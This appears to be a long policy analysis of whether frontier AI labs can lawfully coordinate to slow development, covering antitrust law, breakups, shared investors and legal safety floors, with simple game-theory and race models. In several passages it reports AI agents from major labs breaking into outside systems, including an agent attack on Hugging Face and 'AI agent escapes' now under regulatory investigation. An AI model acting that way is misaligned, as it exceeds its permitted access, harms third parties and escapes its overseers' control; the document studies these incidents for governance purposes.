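The company cooperates if p × a + (1 − p) × b is greater than p × c + (1 − p) × d, where p is the chance it gives to the other company cooperating. Its payoff from cooperating is a if the other company also cooperates and b if it doesn't. Its payoff from not cooperating is c or d in the same two cases. If a, b, c and d are 10, 0, 8 and 4, the company cooperates when p is above two-thirds.

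With more than two labs, each lab has to trust more rivals. Suppose one defector is enough to spoil the agreement, and each lab is 90% confident, independently, that each rival will cooperate. With four labs, each has three rivals, and the chance that all three cooperate is 73%, which is enough. With five labs, the chance that all four rivals cooperate is 66%, which is just too low, so a court-ordered breakup that turned four labs into five would end the cooperation. But if the labs became more afraid of racing, and d fell from 4 to 2, the required chance would drop to one half and as many as seven labs could cooperate. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that a serious scare could outweigh the effect of a few extra competitors.

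Askell and colleagues leave the effect of the number of developers to later research. But like Armstrong and colleagues, they expect frontrunners to behave worse when the race is close, so splitting a leading lab into equal halves would make cooperation harder.

They are hopeful about repeated dealings, in which companies can build trust and retaliate against those that cheat. Very fast progress would weaken this, because the companies might deal with each other only once. They also stress that companies can agree on a level of safety and still compete on everything else, a distinction that became important in the legal dispute.

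### What the labs have agreed so far

The oldest body for cooperation is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to share safety research and good practice. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's models. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that they used only publicly released models, possibly because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention. Commercial secrecy would explain this choice equally well.

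On 28 July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff from several labs published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI's Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

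Amodei followed on 12 September with an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", which proposed three steps. First, labs would let independent evaluators such as METR work inside the company with access much like an employee's, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Second, the industry would coordinate on the pace of progress, and third, countries would cooperate. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all expressed support the same day. Altman also promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI, and Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes him as seeing no need "to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation". That applies to the first step, which any lab can take by itself, but the second requires rivals to agree.

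The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September, is closer to the first step. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, a committee of each company's board and an external auditor, and that President Trump would name someone to oversee it. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. Every part of it concerns one company's dealings with its own board, its auditor or the government, so a breakup would hardly affect it. Each new company could sign separately. The accord sets no limit on speed, so it does not create a common pace.

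### What American law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se and don't consider any justification for them. Agreements to limit output are usually illegal per se, and a joint pause might be too, because it is an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

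In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, argues that the danger depends on how labs design the pause. He starts from a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on it, tells the others, and they stop work on similar models until someone has fixed the problem. It comes in three main versions:

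- *Each lab decides for itself, under public pressure.* This carries little legal risk, because Section 1 applies only to agreements.
- *Each lab signs a separate contract with the same auditor*, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, but one lab's failed test still keeps another lab's product off the market.
- *The labs sign a formal agreement with one another.* A court could treat this as illegal per se.

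Felstead observes that notification, verification and penalties for cheating make a pause effective but also prove that an agreement exists. The most effective pauses would therefore carry the most legal risk. More labs would worsen this problem. Two labs might manage with an informal understanding, but six would probably need written terms and inspections, which a plaintiff could use as evidence in court.

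Labs might lose even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and only Congress can decide otherwise. A court might be more lenient toward an agreement meant to reduce catastrophic risks to people who buy nothing from the labs, but a company's lawyers could not count on it. Losing defendants pay three times the damage they caused, and states and customers can sue as well as the federal government.

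OpenAI's charter promises to stop competing with a safer project and start helping it. It would be lawful for OpenAI only to stop competing. But the project would have to accept OpenAI's help, so Felstead thinks that carrying out the promise could count as an agreement to restrict output.

### The missing guidelines

From 2000 to 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations* explains that these included a safety zone, under which the agencies would not normally challenge a collaboration if its members together had no more than 20% of each market it affected. The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, because they thought the document had fallen behind the case law. The law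 did not change, but companies no longer had official guidance on how the agencies would apply it.

The withdrawal probably matters less for a joint slowdown than for joint research. The leading labs together presumably have much more than a fifth of the market for frontier models, so the old zone would not have covered an agreement among all of them. A breakup could have brought some smaller collaborations inside it. If a court had split a lab with 24% of the market in half, for example, one half could have run joint tests with a competitor that had 8%, though those two labs could not have set the pace for the whole industry.

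The agencies asked for comments on new guidelines in February 2026 but seem not to have replaced the old ones by December. The Justice Department published AI guidance on 3 December, but STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026) describes it as advice to prosecutors on judging companies' internal compliance programmes.

### What Felstead proposes

Felstead wants narrow changes and rejects a general exemption for AI labs. The first change would amend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which requires courts to judge joint research projects under the rule of reason and can limit damages to the actual loss. The act doesn't cover agreements to restrict output, but Congress could extend it to restrictions that respond to a specific danger, such as a newly discovered capability, provided they were public, temporary and open to review.

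He also suggests an exemption for sharing safety information, modelled on the one Congress created in 2015 for companies that share information about cybersecurity threats. Without action from Congress, the agencies could write new guidelines that include AI safety, and labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review, which tells a company whether the department is likely to challenge a specific plan. Congress could also order labs to stop at certain capability levels. Felstead thinks this would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

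The proposals differ in how much protection they give. Companies can learn from guidelines and reviews what federal agencies intend to do, but customers and states can still sue. The limits on damages would reduce what companies could lose in those lawsuits, but only an exemption or a legal duty would remove most of the risk.

### The charge that pacing would be a cartel

CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that in his essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption that would let them slow development together.

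Officials past and present were sceptical. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their replies:

- Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that established labs might use both to keep newcomers out.
- Stanley Woodward, the senior official running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law had enough room for safety work and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting".
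- Jonathan Kanter, who led the division under President Biden, said that labs can make safe products without coordinating, and that the law already allows genuine collaboration on safety and security.
- Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already cover dangerous products and contain no exemption for AI.

The replies address sharing information better than slowing down. Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the agencies said that companies could usually share technical details of cyber threats. Labs could share newly found weaknesses in their models in much the same way. But the statement did not cover agreements about output or release dates, so labs that want to set a common pace cannot rely on it. None of the four officials explained how existing law could permit such an agreement, and Kanter's view implies that the law should not permit one.

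Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) on 18 September. They claim that the companies reached an unlawful agreement through Amodei's essay and his rivals' public replies, and that the July statement was an early stage of it (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The subscribers, who hope to represent all paying customers, say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. They accept that any company is free to slow down on its own.

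The evidence Huamani describes consists largely of public statements, and endorsing an idea falls short of agreeing to carry it out. The suit may well fail. It still harms coordination because it came six days after the essay, and the next executive who considers supporting a rival's proposal will know about it.

Labs could profit from a joint slowdown even if it made nobody safer, because a lab that skips a training run saves billions of dollars while its customers keep paying. Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Safety rules can also exclude competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, by aicentral, points out that a lab that helps set the test for a new capability also influences when a rival's model passes it. Labs could have these motives and still sincerely fear accidents. Regulators might tell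 a safety pause from a cartel by checking whether a test result triggered it, whether an outsider decides when it ends, and whether the labs spend the savings on safety research.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, consulted experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November. Their most common answer was that the labs need no antitrust exemption but that guidance would help. One contributor warned that antitrust agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety, because they have no expertise in safety and might next have to consider other social goals. Another recalled that industries have often used safety as an excuse for anticompetitive standards. Evan Miller, a lawyer, describes several existing routes to coordination in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* and thinks that labs have more room to coordinate than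 the argument about a waiver suggests.

Congress has come closest to acting through the annual defence bill, in which senators had at one point secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to Gold (2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). In October Anthropic was showing lawmakers a draft bill that would let a federal judge stop a model that posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* also reports that one legal expert considers the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House of Representatives that summer. Anthropic's draft would allow judges to stop individual models but would not set a pace for AI development, so labs that wanted to slow down together would still need to make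 an agreement and defend it under antitrust law.

### What a breakup would change

Only a horizontal breakup would immediately add a party to the talks, and its effect on the agreement depends on which lab a court splits. In the price model, a firm with a market share of s keeps to the agreement if δ is at least 1 − s, so the smallest firm is the first to break it. Four equal labs need a δ of at least 0.75. If a court halves one of them, each half has 12.5% of the market and needs 0.875. But if one lab has 55% and three others have 15% each, the small labs already need 0.85, and splitting the large lab into two with 27.5% each doesn't raise that requirement.

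This also weakens the argument for keeping a dominant lab that could set the terms. Such a lab would have a lot to lose from an accident that discredited the industry, and it could threaten to outspend any rival that exceeded the agreed pace. But its smaller rivals would still have the most to gain from cheating and would have reason to suspect that the terms favored the leader. No lab is this dominant in late 2026, so a breakup would at most prevent such a leader from emerging later.

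The legal fight over a breakup could frighten companies away from safety talks before any split. A company fighting a breakup suit has good reason to avoid meetings where rivals discuss holding back products, since the government could use the minutes against it. Google's behaviour suggests that such litigation does not deter all cooperation. According to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026), a federal judge imposed new conduct rules on Google's advertising business on 2 September 2026 but refused to make it sell its advertising exchange. Ten days later Hassabis publicly backed Amodei. But a public reply commits Google to very little, and its lawyers might have objected to a signed agreement.

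A breakup order could also make safety talks easier. The judge in the advertising case appointed a compliance monitor and a technical committee for six years. A court that split a lab could have similar officials supervise safety talks between the two halves and specify in advance which topics are allowed. Customers would find it harder to portray court-supervised talks as a conspiracy, although the order would not protect other labs unless they joined.

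### Shared investors

Amazon and Microsoft each own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which already connects the two labs without any agreement. A shared investor has less to gain from a race between its labs, and an accident that frightened the public would hurt both investments. It may also hear about both labs' plans, and as their cloud supplier it can see some of what they are doing. In principle, it could reassure each lab that the other was keeping to a common pace.

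Amazon owns a larger share of Anthropic than of OpenAI, so it would not be neutral between them. If OpenAI took $100 of value from Anthropic by speeding up, Amazon would lose $14.60 on its Anthropic shares and gain $5 on its OpenAI shares. It would therefore have a much stronger interest in OpenAI slowing down than in Anthropic doing so. Amazon also has no votes at Anthropic, so it could try to persuade the company to slow down but could not instruct it to.

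An investor that carried promises between two labs could create the same legal problem as a direct agreement and become a defendant too. Forcing the cloud companies to sell their stakes would therefore close a channel that labs already can't use to agree on a pace without legal risk. The companies would lose only a modest financial interest in restraint and some knowledge of what both labs are doing.

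Spinning off a lab could strengthen the ownership links between AI companies, at least for a time. If Google separated DeepMind by giving its shareholders stock in the new company, the same people and funds would own both on the first day. Large index funds would keep shares in both, as well as in Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. These funds hold small stakes and rarely interfere in product decisions, but a breakup order aimed at the cloud companies' crossholdings would leave the funds' shares in place.

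## The case that large integrated companies are harder to oversee

If labs cannot reliably or lawfully agree to slow down, governments have to make them careful. Some reformers doubt that governments can do this while a few companies own so much of the industry. They worry about conflicts of interest, political influence, governments' dependence on the companies and reluctance to punish them, and errors that spread through many products.

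### Khan's proposal

Lina Khan's New York Times essay *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the AI Giants. Use Them* appeared just after six companies signed the White House accord in September 2026. It compares the accord with Meta's self-governance schemes, which began around 2018 and, in Khan's view, served mainly to hold off government scrutiny. According to Khan, jury trials later revealed that Meta had concealed evidence that its products seriously harmed children and teenagers.

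Khan's essay is mostly about existing law. She points out that product liability, negligence and consumer protection law already apply to AI companies, and that executives can be personally liable. She also wants Congress to consider mandatory testing of advanced AI systems, independent supervision, and breakups. She thinks breakups would prevent the conflicts of interest that arise when a dominant company controls a critical technology, its inputs and its distribution. In the WBOI interview *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026), she cited bank supervision, in which government examiners monitor risk inside each bank, and the tests that drug companies must complete before selling a medicine.

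The essay mentions breakups in only part of one sentence, and Khan doesn't explain how they would improve testing or supervision. Neither testing nor supervision seems to require breakups, since bank examiners supervise some very large banks. The essay's main AI examples, Dario Amodei's proposals and the attack on Hugging Face, involve Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both independent developers.

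### Conflicts of interest

A company that sells software built on someone else's model has reason to complain when the model fails, and it can complain to a regulator. If one company owns both the model and the software, the people who notice the fault work for the company that would be harmed by disclosing it. The European Union's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act, has opened a reporting channel for companies that build on other developers' models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A Google product team building on Google's own model has less reason to use that channel than an outside company does.

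But outside customers don't always speak up. Microsoft at first denied having tested GPT-4 in Bing in India, and OpenAI, which depended on Microsoft for compute, had little to gain from arguing with it in public.

Independent labs have conflicts of interest too. *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, by Databricks co-founder Andy Konwinski, describes an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen its model's answers when a user appeared to be training a competing AI. Anthropic reversed the policy after researchers objected. *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners* (Ramzanali and Wheeler, 2026) describes a wider conflict, in which model companies compete with the startups that build on their models, and proposes banning unfair discrimination in price, speed or quality. The AI Now Institute also wants clear rules against companies favouring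 their own products, alongside structural separation. Such rules could reduce some conflicts without a breakup, but they wouldn't give a product team any more reason to report its own company's model.

### Influence and dependence

Corrigan (2025), in *AI Monopolies Are Coming. Now's the Time to Stop Them*, argues that concentration gives powerful companies more room to shape, block or fight regulation. One reason is that a large company keeps more of what its lobbying gains. If a law would cost the industry $6 billion, a monopolist would save all of it by defeating the law, while each of six equal companies would save only $1 billion and would prefer that the others pay for the campaign. A trade association can partly solve this problem by splitting the cost among its members.

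Vertical separation could also create companies that want different laws. A cloud company without a lab would lose little from strict testing rules for models and might support them.

So far, though, independent developers have had plenty of political access. OpenAI and Anthropic both signed the White House accord, and Anthropic has shown lawmakers its own draft bill. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a working group of executives and officials to design government vetting of new models (Hatheway 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). If the government needs AI companies' expertise to write the rules, it will depend on them whether they are independent or part of a larger company.

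Dependence on cloud services is a stronger argument for separation. The Financial Times opinion article *AI poses a new antitrust problem* warns that Washington is encouraging Microsoft, Amazon and Google to present themselves as guardians of AI, much as it once treated Facebook and Google as national champions. A government can replace a model fairly quickly, but moving an agency's records and software to another cloud can take years. If Azure and Microsoft's models belonged to different companies, officials could punish the model company without risking the cloud services they rely on.

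The Pentagon had more power in its dispute with Anthropic because it could turn to OpenAI, but Anthropic was the side asking for tighter limits. Making a government less dependent on a lab improves safety only if the government uses that freedom to demand more care.

### Errors that spread and errors that rivals catch

Even after vertical separation, one faulty model could still reach billions of people. Ramzanali and Wheeler note that app developers already build mainly on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so a fault in one of those models would reach many companies that the model's developer does not own.

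Suppose 100 apps are split evenly among four AI models. A flaw in one model affects 25 apps, whether the model's developer owns all of them or none. Independent app makers could end the damage sooner by switching to another model. But an integrated company can update all its products together, while 25 separate companies might install a fix at different times. Adding a fifth, different model would reduce the number of affected apps to 20 if the apps were again split evenly. Splitting one lab in two would not reduce the number if both halves kept using the same model.

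Some advocates of competition also expect rivals to find one another's mistakes. AI Now and Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, treat competition as a check on AI companies alongside government. Konwinski argues more directly about safety, writing, "Safety is error correction". He thinks medicine and aviation improved because talented people could openly challenge assumptions, and he wants well-funded public research so that scientists can study frontier AI without joining a private lab.

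The events of 2026 support part of this argument. Hugging Face announced the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents, and the research lab Transluce later found signs of other possible incidents. An August opinion article in Fortune (2026) therefore goes too far in claiming that the public knew of the labs' hacking failures only because the companies chose to disclose them. But a victim and an outside research group found these problems, not competing labs. Researchers could do more of this work with better access to models, which doesn't require a breakup. Correcting errors after they happen also offers less protection against a catastrophe, which people may not survive.

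### Comparing one company with another

A regulator that supervises only one company can't easily tell whether that company's problems are avoidable. If the only frontier lab reports ten serious incidents per million test runs, ten might be the best anyone can do. If there were two similar labs that reported two and three, the regulator would have good reason to question the first lab's methods.

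Andrei Shleifer turned this idea into a method of regulation in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). He considered a regulator that sets prices for several similar local monopolies but doesn't know how low their costs could be. If the regulator bases each firm's price on that firm's own costs, the firm gains nothing by reducing them. Shleifer proposed basing each firm's price on the average cost of the others, so that a firm keeps whatever it saves. If three firms have costs of $80, $100 and $120 per unit, the first receives $110 and earns $30 on each unit, while the third receives $90 and loses $30.

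A safety regulator could compare labs' incident rates, testing times or spending on safeguards in the same way. Publishing the comparison or inspecting the worst performer more often would also put pressure on a lab, so the regulator would not need to set prices.

The objection is that a regulator with a small staff may watch three companies better than ten. Suppose a regulator measures each lab's safety practices with some error and compares one lab with the average of the others. Suppose also that doubling the inspectors at a lab halves the variance of that error, a measure of how widely the estimates scatter. With N labs and a fixed number of inspectors per lab, the variance of the comparison is proportional to 1 + 1/(N − 1), which falls as N grows. If the same total staff must cover every lab, it is proportional to N²/(N − 1), which rises. The table sets the figure for three labs at 1.5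 in both cases.

| Labs | Same staff per lab | Same total staff |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.00 | 1.33 |
| Three | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Four | 1.33 | 1.78 |
| Ten | 1.11 | 3.70 |

A fourth lab makes a regulator's comparisons more accurate if the regulator hires inspectors for it, but less accurate if its staff stays the same. Most of the benefit of adding labs comes from the first few. With a fixed staff, comparisons are most accurate with two labs, but if the two differ, the regulator can't tell whether one is careless or the other unusually careful.

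Comparing labs also fails if they all make the same mistake. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all broke into outside systems in 2026, so a regulator that judged each lab against the others might have considered inadequate barriers normal. Labs could also agree on what to report, and the talks needed to set a common pace would give them a chance to.

Vertical separation could make labs easier to compare without increasing their number. When Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to tell investors about its compute commitments and its dependence on cloud companies. A separately listed DeepMind would have to publish similar information, which Google can now combine with its other businesses' results.

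Staff are also a source of information, and an engineer who objects to a lab's practices can speak more freely if another lab will hire them. Jan Leike, for instance, joined Anthropic soon after leaving OpenAI and criticising its priorities. A breakup would add such an employer only if it created another lab, and OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements show that a lab can discourage former staff from speaking even when they have other job offers. The AI Office has also launched a whistleblower tool, which could help staff at any company.

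The EU's rules make integrated companies simpler to supervise in one respect. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office oversees both a general-purpose model and the AI systems its developer builds on it, while national authorities supervise most other AI systems. If a breakup moved ChatGPT to a separate company, the AI Office would still oversee OpenAI's models, but responsibility for the app could pass to national authorities. AI built into the very large platforms and search engines that the EU designates is an exception.

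### Boeing and the 737 MAX

Khan has used Boeing as a warning against treating companies as national champions, according to AlterNet's *'Canary in the coal mine'*. Boeing has been the only American manufacturer of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and Airbus is its only major competitor.

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011, several months after Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320. The MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two. False readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

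The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing employees do much of its certification work. An international panel of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments and never fully understood the system. The FAA office responsible for Boeing had about 45 people to oversee about 1,500 Boeing employees doing delegated work.

The final report of the House of Representatives' transportation committee, published in 2020, blamed several things:

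- *Competition with Airbus*, which put pressure on Boeing's costs and schedule. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave it a reason to play down MCAS.
- *Poor technical assumptions*, especially about how quickly pilots would recognise and correct a malfunction.
- *Concealment* of important information from the FAA, airlines and pilots.
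- *Conflicts of interest* among Boeing employees who represented the FAA. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of those who responded said they felt undue pressure.
- *Boeing's influence over the FAA*, whose managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts.

The Boeing case supports both sides of the argument about breakups. The national regulator failed even though it had only one manufacturer to watch, so having a single company to oversee doesn't guarantee accountability. But the committee also blamed competitive pressure, and one strong rival was enough to create it. Congress responded in 2020 by tightening the FAA's control over delegated work, without splitting Boeing.

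Boeing's experience with vertical separation is not encouraging either. In 2005 it sold a major fuselage factory, which became Spirit AeroSystems, and in 2025 it bought most of the company back. Boeing agreed to the purchase after a panel blew off a 737 MAX in January 2024, and gave safety and quality as reasons.

The criminal case against Boeing is some evidence that governments hesitate to punish a company they need. The Justice Department charged Boeing in 2021 with conspiring to deceive the FAA, but postponed prosecution in return for payments and reforms. In 2024 the department found that Boeing had broken the agreement, yet it dropped the case in 2025. A conviction could have endangered Boeing's government contracts. However, prosecutors cited the risk of losing at trial, so the government's dependence on Boeing may not have been the deciding factor.

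AI labs, like Boeing, do most of the testing of their own products. Owning a cloud business or a search engine doesn't create that problem, and a spun-off lab would still test its own models unless a law required someone else to do it.

### What regulators did in 2026

The AI Office gained power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information later that month. According to Mondaq, one set asked leading developers about security, outside testing and monitoring after release, and another asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The European Commission did not name the recipients, so outsiders can't compare how integrated and independent companies responded.

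Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in November that all the companies had replied to the safety questions, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. She had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models had caused them and which had affected Europe. The companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but the Commission still lacked a complete picture. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes her as saying that officials had learned of some cases from the press and that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

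The European Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agent escapes, possibly in December, though the decision could slip to January, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Officially it has only requested information. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Act exempts some research and that lawyers disagree about whether the act covers these incidents. The Commission is also building secure facilities for testing advanced models, according to etailment's *KI-Anbieter erhalten erste AI-Act-Anfragen* (2026). These could make it less dependent on what companies choose to report.

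In the United States, the FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer and confirmed the investigation on 30 September. It also covers METR, the evaluator that investigated OpenAI's agents, according to Capelouto and Gold (2026) in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents about security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. The agency is looking for unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers, according to Curi (2026) in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*. Its consumer protection authority covers misleading safety claims, but is an awkward basis for judging whether a lab is developing AI too quickly.

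On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. It made similar demands of people at other AI companies but did not name them (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By 4 November it had taken no formal action against either company (Infobae, 2026, *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad*). Khan doubted that the agency would seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president. The demands to Anthropic, whose chief executive signed the accord at the White House, are some evidence against her view.

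Meta and Google had disclosed break-ins too, but they did not receive the EU's further questions or the FTC's publicly confirmed demands for documents. The pattern fits the argument that integrated companies are harder to oversee, but it is weak evidence. Regulators choosing two of the four companies at random would pick both independents, OpenAI and Anthropic, one time in six. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face was also unusually large, and OpenAI and Anthropic published more details for investigators to follow up. The FTC has said that more organisations will receive demands.

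Outside AI safety, regulators have acted against an integrated company. In July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, which places extra duties on the largest platforms, and by September Google had changed how it displays search results. But the fine was well under 1% of Google's annual revenue, and American judges have refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or its advertising exchange.

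A breakup could also reduce the largest fine a regulator can impose. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of a company's annual sales. If the Commission counted the whole group's sales, a company with sales of $400 billion could be fined up to $12 billion. A spun-off lab with sales of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million for the same harm.

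## Legal minimum safety requirements when there are more competitors

Regulators in 2026 mostly investigated accidents after they happened. Governments can also try to prevent accidents with a safety floor, a legal minimum of safety practice for every developer the law covers. If the law requires a lab and all its rivals to keep a safeguard, the lab can't gain time by skipping it. But labs can still compete on speed, including by skipping safeguards the law doesn't require.

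The race model by Armstrong and colleagues can be extended to show how the effect of a legal minimum safety requirement depends on the number of labs. Suppose an AI is safe only if two safeguards both work: testing for dangerous capabilities, which an inspector can check, and research into the model's goals, which is much harder to inspect. Each team chooses the probability that each safeguard works, and raising either probability slows the team down. If no team knows any team's skill, including its own, and maximum skill and enmity both equal 1, each team chooses 0.5 for both safeguards when there are two teams and 0.25 when there are four. The table gives the chance of disaster with no legal minimum and with a minimum of 0.95.

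| Teams | No floor | Floor on one safeguard | Floor on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 75% | 53% | 10% |
| Three | 89% | 68% | 10% |
| Four | 94% | 76% | 10% |

When the law sets a minimum for both safeguards, the number of teams no longer affects risk. A minimum for only one safeguard makes every race safer, but going from two teams to four still adds about 24 percentage points of risk, compared with 19 when there is no minimum. Competition still erodes the unregulated safeguard, and risk has more room to rise because it starts lower.

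In this model, only the winner can cause a disaster. If every lab can cause one, each additional lab adds some risk even when all of them obey the law.

### Minimum quality standards

Economists have studied minimum quality standards for other products. In *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979), Hayne Leland considered markets such as medicine, where buyers can't judge quality before they pay. Good and bad sellers then get the same price, so the good ones leave and average quality falls. A minimum standard keeps out the worst sellers. Leland found that it is most likely to help when buyers care a lot about quality, better quality is cheap to provide, and demand responds little to price.

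He also warned that a profession that writes its own standard will tend to set it too high, because keeping out competitors raises prices. The safety frameworks that AI labs publish tend instead to be too lax, because each framework binds only the lab that wrote it, so strict rules slow that lab but not its rivals.

Uri Ronnen's *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991) fits AI better in one respect, because better quality in his model raises a firm's fixed costs, much as safety training does. Two firms choose their quality and then their prices. Without a standard, they choose very different qualities to avoid competing for the same customers. A standard slightly above the lower-quality firm's choice forces that firm to improve. The higher-quality firm also improves to keep some distance, but the gap narrows and the firms compete harder on price, so customers gain.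 Tommaso Valletti showed in 2000 that a standard lowers overall welfare if firms compete by choosing how much to produce, as labs that are short of chips partly do.

These models don't cover accidents that hurt people outside the market, which are the main reason to want minimum safety requirements for dangerous AI. They do show that a minimum requirement can change the number of firms. In the earlier example, the industry has room for six labs, each spending $20 billion a year to stay at the frontier. A requirement that cost each lab another $4 billion a year would leave room for only five, undoing a breakup that had added one lab.

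### A higher safety share with and without a speed limit

In Gan's race model, three labs each use 5% of their compute for safety. Gan also calculates what would happen if every lab had to use more.

| Compute each lab uses for safety | Compute racing labs use for capability research | Chance of catastrophe when labs race | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
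| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75.0% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety compute makes safety researchers learn only about 1.6 times as fast, because Gan assumes that half their learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of the safety share. By his formulas, this faster learning would cut the chance of catastrophe to about 46% if the labs kept their research share at 50%. Instead they raise that share to 75%, because a safer AI model gives them less reason to wait. The chance of catastrophe then falls only to 53.6%, so racing cancels about a quarter of the reduction.

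The labs can't go any faster than this, because safety and research already take all their compute, leaving none for customers. Real labs need income from customers, which Gan leaves out, so they would probably speed up less. Even so, in the last two columns, a common rule on speed with the original 5% safety share does far better than a 25% safety share without one.

A regulator would also struggle to enforce a minimum share for safety work. Much of the work that makes a model follow instructions reliably also makes it more useful, and a lab could relabel that work as safety. None of the laws described below sets such a minimum.

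### The laws in force and on the way

The EU's AI Act comes closest to setting a legal minimum for developers' conduct. Any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU must document it and publish a summary of its training data. If training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, and the developer must also evaluate and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine developers and require them to withdraw models from the market.

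California's SB 53 sets two levels of requirements for developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). Every such developer must publish a short report with each release, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large frontier developer", which together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise its risk assessments and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.

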